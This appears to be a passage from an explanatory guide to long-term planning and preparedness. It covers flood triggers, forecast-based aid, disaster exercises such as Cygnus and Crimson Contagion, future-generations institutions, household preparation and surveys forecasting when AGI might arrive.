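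They then choose what to do now, including anything that keeps later routes open. The town installs the barriers and reserves land for the wall before anyone builds houses on it. Finally, they set a trigger early enough to leave time for the next step. If the wall takes eight years to build and flood levels rise by 2 centimetres a year, levels will rise by 16 centimetres during construction, so the town must start building by the time they are 24 centimetres higher. A trigger at 20 centimetres leaves two years to spare.

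The Dutch have planned this way for the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a sea dam. The lake drains into the sea at low tide, and draining it becomes harder as the sea rises. Under a 2014 strategy, the government would use pumps to keep the lake's average winter level unchanged until 2050, but could let it rise by up to 30 centimetres afterwards. This lets the country avoid paying for higher dykes around the lake before it knows whether it will need them.

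Natural variation can make triggers hard to read. A few dry years can hide a rising trend, and one bad flood can make it look steeper than it is, so the town should also track rainfall and the condition of the riverbed. Some dangers, such as earthquakes, give no usable sign, and for others the sign comes too late. The Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters* notes, for example, that cutting carbon emissions is not an effective way to lower temperatures after they have risen a lot.

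People may also ignore a trigger when acting on it becomes expensive. The town can make this less likely by setting money aside and naming the official who must start the work. The same problem affects if-then commitments, in which AI developers promise safety measures if their models reach stated capabilities.

### Aid that arrives on a flood forecast

Humanitarian agencies have used triggers in real disasters. They traditionally raised money after a flood, so help often arrived months later. Under *forecast-based aid*, donors agree beforehand which forecast will trigger payment, how much they will pay and what the agencies will do with the money.

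In Bangladesh in 2020, United Nations agencies used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna river. They would get ready if a forecast showed that a severe flood was likely in about ten days, and act if a more reliable five-day forecast also showed one. The forecasts met both conditions in July, and the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent some 23,000 households about $53 each, just before or during the peak of the flood. The aid came around 100 days earlier than it had after the 2019 floods.

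Ashley Pople and colleagues later surveyed about 9,000 households, only some of which had received the money. Those that had were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed at lower cost.

This is good evidence that a trigger can get money to people quickly, and that the money helps. It is weaker evidence that early aid works better than late aid, because the study mainly compared households that received the payment with households that didn't. To test the timing, researchers would need to give other households the same amount after the flood. The Jamuna is also a favourable case for a trigger, since forecasters have many past floods to learn from and can see the water coming from upstream.

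A useful trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm. Suppose it costs the town $200,000 to put up its barriers, and doing so prevents $2 million of damage if the river overflows. The town should put them up whenever the forecast chance of an overflow is above 10%, even though most alarms near that level will be false. Cash payments waste less in a false alarm, because a poor family can still use the money. Crews who put up barriers for nothing several times may stop hurrying, so the town should tell them beforehand how many false alarms to expect.

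### Paying to look for asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could ruin harvests around the world. One that size hits the Earth about every 500,000 years on average, a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Weitzman thought asteroids were less worrying than climate change, partly because the odds are almost known from their orbits and the record of past collisions.

The United States paid to look for large asteroids anyway. In July 1994, while pieces of a comet were crashing into Jupiter, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find those whose orbits come near the Earth's. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of those wider than a kilometre within ten years. The search was cheap, at perhaps $4 million a year according to an old estimate in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*. Astronomers passed 90% a few years late, around 2011, and have now found about 95%.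 None of the asteroids they have found is known to threaten the Earth in the next century.

An ordinary expected-loss calculation is enough to justify this spending. If such an impact would kill a billion people, the average toll is 2,000 deaths a year. A search costing $4 million a year would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a tenth of those deaths, because each life saved would cost $20,000. The asteroid would still have to be deflected once found, but a small push can be enough if there are decades of warning. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the time it takes to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

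Smaller asteroids have proved harder to deal with. Those at least 140 metres wide could destroy a city or a region. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of them by the end of 2020, but didn't provide enough money to meet the deadline. By 2025, astronomers had found a little under half of an estimated 25,000. NASA has committed about $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch in 2027 or 2028. It should take about a decade to bring the share close to 90%.

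## Rehearsing plans and keeping them in force between crises

NASA has searched for large asteroids for nearly 30 years without a disaster to keep the public interested. Few plans get such steady attention. Phone numbers change, batteries run down, and the people who understood the plan take other jobs. If a fifth of an organisation's staff leave each year, only about half of those who rehearsed a plan will still be there three years later (0.8^3). Another rehearsal will show which parts no longer work, but it helps only if someone fixes them.

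### How to run a tabletop exercise

A *tabletop exercise* is a rehearsal in which decision-makers talk through their response to an imagined crisis as it unfolds. Because nobody moves patients or unplugs computers, it can take a single morning and require little more than the participants' time. The hospital in the scenario example could use one to test its local copy of patient records, which it bought in case its cloud provider failed.

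The organisers need an objective specific enough that the hospital could fail to meet it. "Find out whether the night staff can give every patient the right drugs for 12 hours without the provider" is much better than "Test our resilience", which is too vague.

They then invite the people who would make the decisions in a real emergency. If only the chief executive can turn ambulances away, she or her deputy has to attend. Otherwise someone will say "I'd ask the chief executive", and nobody will find out what she would decide. The exercise also needs a night nurse, a pharmacist, a computer technician and, if possible, someone from the ambulance service.

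A facilitator describes the opening situation and adds new information, which exercise planners call *injects*, at set times. At 2 a.m. the screens freeze. At 2.20 the provider admits that it doesn't know why. At 3 a.m. the pharmacist finds that the latest printed drug list is four days old, and at 4 a.m. a reporter phones. Participants should hear only what they would know at that hour. When the nurse says she would fetch the paper forms, the facilitator asks where they are, and may send someone to look.

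People have to be able to admit during an exercise that they don't know what to do. The US government's exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), therefore recommends an experienced facilitator who reminds everyone that they are in a "no-fault environment".

During a rehearsal, an observer writes down each decision, who made it and what they knew at the time. Right afterwards, the group uses these notes to discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well and what to change. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, such reviews work better with objective records than with memory alone. Teams also learn more about their teamwork when they lead the review themselves.

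Finally, every lesson needs an owner and a date. For example, the head of pharmacy can arrange by 1 March for every ward to print a new drug list each night, and the night manager can check the lists each week. A lesson as vague as "improve communications" can't be completed. The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* distinguishes lessons identified from lessons implemented, and requires evidence that practice has improved before a lesson counts as implemented. The hospital could get that evidence by repeating the 3 a.m. part of the exercise in April.

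### Whether exercises improve the real response

A tabletop exercise is a good way to discover that staff are confused about who decides what, or that two hospitals each plan to send their patients to the other. It can't show whether the local copy of the records would load, because participants only describe what they would do. To test that, the hospital has to disconnect some computers, perhaps starting with one ward on a quiet afternoon. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years.

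The Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and left 116 needing medical treatment, provides some of the most direct evidence on whether exercises help. Two months earlier, local health services had held two exercises on mass casualties. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals practised responding in real time to a simulated attack on Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, and the health services followed that plan on the night of the bombing.

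For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. Of the 28 who had attended the Socrates exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended the Elsa exercise. Interviews with 21 responders gave some convincing examples. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone round. One responder had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and staff had fixed problems with blood supplies that Socrates had exposed.

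The researchers overstate this when they call it "strong objective evidence", because the health workers were judging their own performance and those who valued the exercises may have been more likely to answer. Those who had attended an exercise felt better trained than those who hadn't, but the two groups rated their own performance and their organisation's coordination similarly. Some staff who missed the exercises said they had benefited from working with colleagues who had attended, which could partly explain the similar ratings.

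Other emergency services did much worse that night. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry led by John Saunders also found that the police officer in charge of the early response was overwhelmed. Earlier exercises had exposed this weakness, but the police had not fixed it, whereas the hospitals had fixed their blood supply problems within weeks.

Research on other exercises rarely follows participants into a real emergency. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies with measurable outcomes. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned, but only two, including the Manchester study, examined what they did afterwards. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct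 and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found that most reported their methods poorly.

More evidence supports the review that follows an exercise. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above 78% of it. However, the Australian Catholic University rates the analysis as lower quality in a critical appraisal, partly because it did not examine how much the results varied between studies. Most of the rigorous studies also took place in training, so the gain in a real emergency may be smaller.

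An annual tabletop exercise is still worthwhile for most organisations, because even one discovery, such as an out-of-date drug list, can justify a morning's work. Whether a large national exercise is worthwhile depends much more on what happens afterwards.

### Exercise Cygnus

Britain held a major pandemic rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, a little over three years before Covid-19 arrived. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, prisons and local emergency partnerships responded to an imagined influenza pandemic. It was already in its seventh week and would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

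The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. According to Hallett, whose inquiry examined what happened to those lessons, hospitals, care services and mortuaries could not expand enough to cope. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of support to take them. Many participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans. The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

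In February 2017, the prime minister and other ministers met to discuss pandemic flu, but nobody mentioned that conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. The ministerial committee that created the board never met again, and the board itself did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence "reassuring".

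In June 2020, about five months after Covid-19 reached Britain, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, so at most eight were complete when the virus arrived. Scotland had only eight incomplete. Officials had drafted an emergency law and done some of the work on handling large numbers of deaths. But they had not finished planning how hospitals and care services would cope with a surge of patients, which was probably more important.

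Officials mostly blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which began taking staff and money in late 2018. But the board was already late. In August 2017, the official in charge of civil emergencies had warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. Yellowhammer also had some benefits, including larger stocks of medicines and about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy.

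Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to press for action. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents councils did not get the report until 2020, after another organisation went to court. Care home companies and the nurses' professional body could not learn from it either.

Even if officials had acted on every lesson, Britain would not have been ready for Covid-19. Cygnus began too late in its imagined pandemic to test whether early action could stop the spread, and no other exercise tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had come closer. It dealt with MERS, another coronavirus disease, and produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had used quarantine. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing.

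### Crimson Contagion

The American rehearsal came much closer to the real pandemic. In August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the main four-day exercise in a series called Crimson Contagion. The scenario was a new strain of bird flu that began in China and spread with international travellers. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that officials declared the imagined pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and that by then they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

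*Biodefense* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the confusion that followed. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge. States didn't know whom to ask for information, and regional health officials had no clear guidance on what to tell them. HHS completed its report on the exercise in January 2020, the same month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19.

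GAO did not check each lesson, so there is no count to compare with Britain's. But HHS officials said the pandemic had kept them too busy to address the findings. Officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, said they too had not put solutions in place before the response began.

Nobody could have rebuilt America's stock of medical supplies or passed new laws in the five months between the exercise and the pandemic, but HHS and FEMA might have settled who was in charge. They had also had earlier chances to do so, since federal agencies held at least 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019. In 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from those years, GAO counted 155 problems that involved more than one agency, and poor coordination was the most common kind. The agencies did not routinely review such findings together, so they could mistake a recurring problem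 for a new one.

Hallett has recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would publish a report within three months and, within six months, an action plan naming who will do what. Councils, journalists and opposition politicians could then ask about specific actions. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Its value will depend far more on how many of its lessons officials have put into practice by 2028 than on how many people took part.

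### Four bodies for the long term

Several countries have set up permanent bodies to keep attention on the distant future when no crisis is doing so.

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from across the parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term issues, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies and advises other committees, but it rarely handles bills and controls no programme budget. The committee has made ministers write down their thinking about the future and debate it with parliament. Its effect on specific laws or spending decisions is much harder to identify, because other committees can ignore its advice.

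Finland also has a National Emergency Supply Agency, which pays for emergency stockpiles partly through a levy on energy. In March 2020, the agency could release masks to hospitals while other countries were still looking for suppliers. Its chief executive resigned the next month over a botched purchase of more masks, so secure funding does not guarantee good management. But a stockpile with its own funding is much easier to maintain than one that must compete with schools and hospitals for money each year.

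Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is part of the Prime Minister's Office. It looks for emerging issues, writes scenarios and trains officials. This continues work the government began in the 1990s using Shell's methods. The centre has no legal power over ministries and relies on access to senior civil servants. Much of its advice is confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it changed a decision. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, which gives long-term work unusual continuity but also means few people outside the government can challenge its assumptions.

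Wales has gone further with a 2015 act that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Under the act, a Future Generations Commissioner reviews how well they do so. The bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, and must publish their response. The commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine.

The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had campaigned against it. She may have influenced the decision, but her effect is hard to separate from that of other opponents, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the cost and the damage to protected wetlands as his reasons. In the same year, a judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed under the act, finding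 its duties too general for the courts to enforce in that way.

Israel's Commission for Future Generations had the most power over legislation. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created it in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it. He could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills in areas such as health, education and the environment. Committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, so he could sometimes delay a bill. Most accounts of what he achieved come from him or his colleagues, so it is hard to say which laws he changed. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and abolished the commission in 2010.

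### The American law on global catastrophes

The United States has given this work to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the homeland security department and FEMA to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. They must repeat the assessment at least every ten years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal emergency plans and then test the strategy in an exercise.

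RAND produced the first assessment for the government in October 2024, some months after the law's deadline. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI, and RAND judged that the overall danger was growing. The assessment is the law's most visible result so far and gives officials a common starting point, but the strategy and the exercise are the parts of the law that could change what FEMA can do. Ten years is also a long time between assessments of a technology that changes as fast as AI.

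### Too weak or too strong

Some critics think institutions for the long term let politicians look far-sighted without changing what they do. Others worry that unelected guardians will limit the choices of future voters, who may have different needs and know more than we do.

Considerable evidence supports the first complaint. Of the four bodies, only the Welsh commissioner can point to a prominent decision that went the way it wanted, and its influence on that decision is uncertain. Supporters reply that advice can work slowly, by changing which questions officials ask. That may be true, but it would be hard to disprove and could excuse a body that achieves nothing.

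The second complaint is weaker against these bodies. None of them can veto a law, and Israel's parliament abolished its commission by an ordinary vote. Governments also bind future voters whenever they borrow for 30 years or let a flood defence decay. The complaint would be much stronger against a guardian who could strike down budgets, or whose powers only a large majority could remove.

The most defensible power to give advisers is probably the right to a public answer. A government can reject their advice but has to explain why by a fixed date, and voters can judge the explanation. The same rule would have suited Exercise Cygnus, because ministers would have had to pay to act on each lesson or say publicly that they had chosen not to.

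### How to tell whether a plan is still alive

The quickest way to check whether staff could still carry out a plan is to ask when they last rehearsed it and how many of those who took part still work there. If the hospital held a tabletop exercise two years ago, but the pharmacist and both night managers have since left, that exercise is little evidence that the plan would work tonight. An actual emergency counts as a rehearsal if staff used the plan and reviewed it afterwards.

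The plan should also have a line in this year's budget. The local copy of the records needs storage, software updates and a few hours of someone's time each month. If the hospital paid for the copy once from a special fund and has spent nothing on it since, the copy has probably stopped working.

A named person should own the plan, know that they own it, and have the authority to spend that money. Assigning it to a resilience committee is not enough, especially if the committee hasn't met for a year. A visitor can phone the owner and ask what has changed in the plan since they took over.

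The most revealing document is the list of lessons from the last exercise, with their due dates. Some will be late in any honest organisation. It is a bad sign if the same lesson appears after two consecutive exercises, if managers have moved every deadline more than once, or if they have marked a lesson complete because someone wrote a document about it. The visitor can check a completed lesson, such as the nightly drug list, by going to a ward to see whether today's copy is there.

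## Planning as an individual or household

A family preparing for a disaster has no facilitator to run a rehearsal or inspector to check that it followed through. Meyer and Kunreuther grouped the mistakes behind poor preparation into six biases, and designed the *behavioural risk audit* to help. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that most risk managers work out the danger, design protective measures and then hope people will adopt them. He thinks planners should start with why people might not adopt them.

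### An audit for one family

Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, divide the audit into five steps. Planners name the danger and who faces it, describe how each bias would affect those people, predict the mistake that would follow, design a remedy, and decide which remedies to do first. They treat the biases as fixed and look for measures that work despite them.

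Suppose Ana and Tom live in a sixth-floor flat with their eight-year-old daughter and Ana's father, who sleeps with an electric oxygen machine. They are considering what would happen if they lost power and internet for a week in January. An electric pump supplies water to the upper floors, so their taps would soon run dry. The lift and card payments would stop working too, and mobile service would probably fail once the batteries at the phone masts ran down.

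| Bias | Likely mistake | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | They put off buying a $600 backup battery because they probably won't need it this year | Pay $50 a month for a year |
| Amnesia | After a few quiet years, the stored food is out of date | Store food they normally eat, and replace it as they use it |
| Optimism | They assume the power will be back by evening, as it always has been | Count the risk over the ten years until their daughter leaves home, so that 2% a year becomes 18% |
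| Inertia | They agree to buy water but never do | Add it to a grocery order that repeats until they cancel it |
| Simplification | They buy torches but forget that the taps need electricity | Spend an evening without mains power or water, keeping the oxygen machine plugged in |
| Herding | They do nothing because nobody else in the building has | Prepare together with another family |

The father's oxygen comes first, because he could be in danger within hours. Next, the family could hold the evening without power. It costs nothing, and repeating it every January would also counter amnesia. Kunreuther and Meyer also favour cheap measures that address several biases at once.

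The audit's weakness is that it assumes from the start that people should prepare more. If a week's outage would only cause discomfort that the family would pay $1,000 to avoid, a 2% yearly chance gives an expected loss of $20 a year, and the $600 battery would be hard to justify. The battery is worth buying because of the oxygen machine. Fear could also lead the family to buy a petrol generator, whose carbon monoxide would be far more dangerous in a flat than the cold.

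### Which remedies work

There is reasonable evidence that people take a risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. In a 1978 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny chance of injury on one car journey and told others the roughly one-in-three chance over a lifetime of driving. Of those given the lifetime figure, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of the others, but the study did not measure actual seat belt use.

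Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Kunreuther later ran six experiments with real money at stake. Describing the risk over a longer period made people more willing to protect themselves, and the effect didn't fade when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the results. But the period has to be long enough. According to Chicago Booth, presenting a 1% yearly flood risk as 10% over ten years could help, but presenting 0.1% a year as 1% over ten years might not be enough. The researchers suggested presenting it as 18% over 200 years instead. That period is sensible for a town, but a family may reasonably find it irrelevant because they won't live there that long.

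Automatic renewal relies on inertia, which can be very strong. In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, about 20% chose the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, about 75% kept it. The two states differed in other ways, but a 2019 review of 58 studies also found that defaults had a fairly large effect. The average was 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely.

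Less evidence supports Meyer and Kunreuther's proposal for fixed-price flood policies lasting three to five years. Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan found in a web experiment that offering a two-period policy increased demand for insurance, but a two-round game is weak evidence of how people would respond to five years of real premiums. Automatic renewal can also cost loyal customers money. British insurers charged many of them more than new customers until the regulator banned the practice in 2022. A household should let the policy renew but compare prices each year.

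Plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which psychologists call *implementation intentions*, seem to work best for a single action. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Effects outside the laboratory are often smaller. In a trial with about 3,300 employees of an American company, 33.1% of those who received an ordinary reminder got a flu vaccination at work. Also asking people to write down a date and time raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points. In another trial, with 877 gym members, researchers found no benefit from asking people to plan two weeks of visits in a similar way.

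An "if-then" plan could save Ana's father. Suppose his backup battery lasts eight hours, and getting him down six flights of stairs and to a hospital takes two. The family might agree that if the power has been off for three hours, they will leave. That allows three hours for delays. They also need to know which hospital will take him.

Vividly imagining one's own future also makes people more patient, at least in experiments. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 174 results from 48 articles, mostly about choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above about 67% of it. The effect was stronger when the imagined event was positive, vivid and related to the choice. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty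 affects delay discounting* also found that imagining the future made people more patient, though it failed to replicate earlier findings that reminders of death or poverty change people's patience.

Greater patience doesn't reliably change behaviour, though. In *Does episodic future thinking repair immediacy bias at home* (2020), imagining the future made people more patient but did not change what they chose to buy or how much they ate. *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* (2022) describes a longer trial in which people at risk of diabetes all followed a weight-loss programme. Those who also practised imagining their future became more patient, but the trial did not show that the practice changed their weight, blood sugar or exercise. None of these studies concerned disasters. Ana and Tom could try picturing a warm, well-lit evening during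 a blackout, but this may not lead them to buy the water.

### What governments tell households

In November 2024, Sweden began sending a brochure called *In Case of Crisis or War* to about five million households. It advises people to prepare to manage for at least a week, with water, food that needs little cooking, warm clothes and bedding, a battery-powered radio and some cash. In March 2025, the European Commission proposed that people throughout the EU have enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Preparing also helps people who can't prepare themselves, because emergency services can reach them first if others can manage alone for a few days.

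The difference matters in a small flat, where storage space is limited. At the Swedish figure of three litres of drinking water per person per day, Ana's family needs 36 litres for 72 hours and 84 litres for a week. If they have room for only 36 litres, that is still far better than none. Neither list covers the oxygen machine, so the family should ask the electricity company whether it keeps a register of customers who depend on medical equipment, as British companies do.

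There is little good evidence that brochures change behaviour. Sweden sent its brochure to everyone, so recipients can't be compared with similar people who didn't get it, and the war in Ukraine was giving people another reason to prepare. A more useful study in Los Angeles, published in 2009, randomly assigned 231 Latino residents to receive printed material by post or join a small group discussion led by a trained local person. Both groups reported being better prepared three months later, but the discussion group had improved more. This suggests that a government should spend some of its printing budget on meetings, although the study relied on people's own reports and did not include a group that received neither.

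### Inside a Futures Literacy Laboratory

UNESCO's Futures Literacy Laboratories do not teach emergency preparation. They usually take one or two days and have three stages, which Miller calls reveal, reframe and rethink.

In the first stage, small groups describe what they expect a topic to look like in a particular year, and then what they hope it will look like. They don't have to agree. Each person notes a few details of daily life in that year and shares them. The facilitator then asks about the systems behind those details, who has influence, and what metaphor would sum up that future. Describing expectations and hopes separately helps people notice that they have been making different assumptions about each.

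The second stage is harder, because participants have to describe daily life in a future built on unfamiliar assumptions. Miller's example is a world 30 years ahead in which schools hardly matter but learning is central to everything. Many of the laboratories adapted a scenario of this kind that he had written years earlier. He admits that it did not come from the communities using it, and that they would do better to develop their own.

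In the third stage, participants compare the two sets of futures and write new questions about the present. A group that began by asking how to build more schools might now ask where people in their town already learn things. An optional fourth stage deals with action, but most of the UNESCO laboratories skipped it for lack of time or money.

One shorter version, the three-hour laboratory in Futures Project's *Example of a Futures Literacy Laboratory (3h)* (2023), is about the future of work. Participants begin by standing along an imaginary line from "future is bright" to "future is bleak". In the usual form of this exercise, they then move along a second line according to how much influence they think people have.

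Miller's facilitators were told to steer people away from catastrophes, which he considers too easy to invent because "everything just falls apart". That may suit his purpose, but it makes a laboratory a poor way to prepare for a blackout, when the useful details are how particular things would fail.

### Whether futures literacy can be taught

People can probably learn to give better answers about the future, but there is almost no evidence that they then make better decisions. Miller himself calls the evidence from UNESCO's laboratories proof of concept.

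*Futures participation as anticipatory practice* (Armanto, 2024) tested two one-day workshops on climate and farming in Finland. They were similar in spirit to UNESCO's workshops but not part of its programme. Of 47 participants, 26 completed a questionnaire before and after that measured their *futures consciousness*, which includes long-term thinking, openness to alternatives and belief in their own influence. Their overall scores did not change. This is weak evidence that the workshops failed, because a sample of 26 could easily miss a modest effect and some people had little room to improve. Before the workshop, 25 of the 26 already agreed that they thought about how things might be in the future. In later interviews, six farmers described weighing up alternatives and developing their farms, but there was no comparison group to show whether they would have done so anyway.

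Studies in education have found improvements in futures thinking. *Developing Futures Thinking Literacy Among Middle School Gifted and Regular Students* (2024) covered 877 pupils and had a control group that received ordinary teaching. Pupils who took a futures curriculum improved their questionnaire scores. This is the strongest of these studies, but a course can teach pupils which answers score well without changing what they do. Chan and Erduran (2024), in *Future-Oriented Science Learning and its Effects on Students' Emotions, Futures Literacy*, found small to moderate gains among 38 students after a museum session on climate change. They asked only what the students intended to do, and only after the session.

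In *Futures Lab byStudents*, an account of its own programme, the Copenhagen institute (CIFS) reports that more than twice as many students felt comfortable challenging common assumptions about the future after seven workshops than before. The students rated themselves, and CIFS has an interest in good results. *Futures literacy as a research tool for socio-material revaluation* makes more cautious claims about its own workshops, warning that a change of perspective may not lead to lasting changes in behaviour.

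A better test would randomly assign people to a futures course or to another course of the same length, then check a year later whether they had done something specific, such as storing water. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable for someone who feels stuck on a question to spend an afternoon at a laboratory, but doing so does not replace making a plan.

### A career decision

Suppose Leila, who handles insurance claims for $45,000 a year, worries that software will replace her. She could leave for a two-year course and then earn $60,000 in another occupation. The course would cost $20,000 in fees and $90,000 in lost pay. Earning $15,000 more a year, she would need over seven years in the new job to recover the $110,000.

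She doesn't know whether she'll have seven years. If claims work changes slowly, she can comfortably stay and take the course later. If her job disappears next year, the course costs much less, because she would have lost that pay anyway. If software also takes over the new occupation after four years, she could end up $50,000 worse off than if she had kept her present job throughout.

Some cheaper steps help in all three futures. Leila can save six months of living costs, keep in touch with former colleagues who work elsewhere, and apply for a job each year to find out what employers want. A $2,000 evening course in handling disputed claims would help in the first two futures, but perhaps not in the third. Before spending the money, she could run a premortem, imagining that the plan has failed and asking why.

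She also needs to decide in advance what would make her apply for the full course. Colleges may take applications only once a year, so waiting for a redundancy notice could delay her by months. She might resolve to apply at the next opportunity if the company leaves two posts in her team unfilled. Before applying, she should check whether employers in the new occupation are also leaving posts unfilled.

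The second stage of a futures laboratory could help Leila, who is assuming that she needs to find one occupation that will last. If she imagines a world in which nobody keeps an occupation for more than five years, savings and short courses look much better than a long course. She doesn't have to believe in that world to notice her assumption.

### Risks that no household can reduce alone

Leila's savings will protect her if she loses her job while other employers are hiring. They would protect her much less if software replaced most office work within a few years, because thousands of people would be looking for the same jobs at once. Unemployment insurance, public retraining and taxes would then matter more than anything she had done herself.

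Ana and Tom can likewise reduce the harm from a blackout but not the chance of one. They can't strengthen the grid or keep a hospital's generators running, and their supplies would do little to protect them in a nuclear war. Some families can't afford even a week's food in advance, so advice alone won't protect them.

Some of these problems are small enough for neighbours to solve. If backup power for the building's water pump costs $12,000 and there are 40 flats, each household's share is $300. Ana and Tom would get more from proposing the backup supply at the next residents' meeting than from finding room for another 48 litres of water.

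## Using forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI

Leila's choice between staying in her job and retraining depends partly on how soon AI could do most office work. Much larger decisions about schools, pensions and national security do too. Many forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from next year to the next century, so planning around any one date would be reckless.

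### How far the forecasts differ

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND, is a good guide. It covers two surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

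Wording made an even bigger difference. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The RAND review, which AI models mostly drafted and researchers checked, says the occupation question also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

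More recent forecasts use other definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned experts and superforecasters for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). According to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in November that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally put it at 65%.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
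|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | A commercial AI system that beats a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
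| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Legg, 2026 | An AI agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |

The forecasts in the FRI rows are conditional on such a system arriving before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Legg's standard is also much lower than FRI's. AI might match a typical person in 2027 and still take years to beat the best tax lawyers and structural engineers.

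Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to different views on whether making today's kind of AI larger will be enough, how fast businesses will adopt it, and how much progress will speed up once AI does the research itself.

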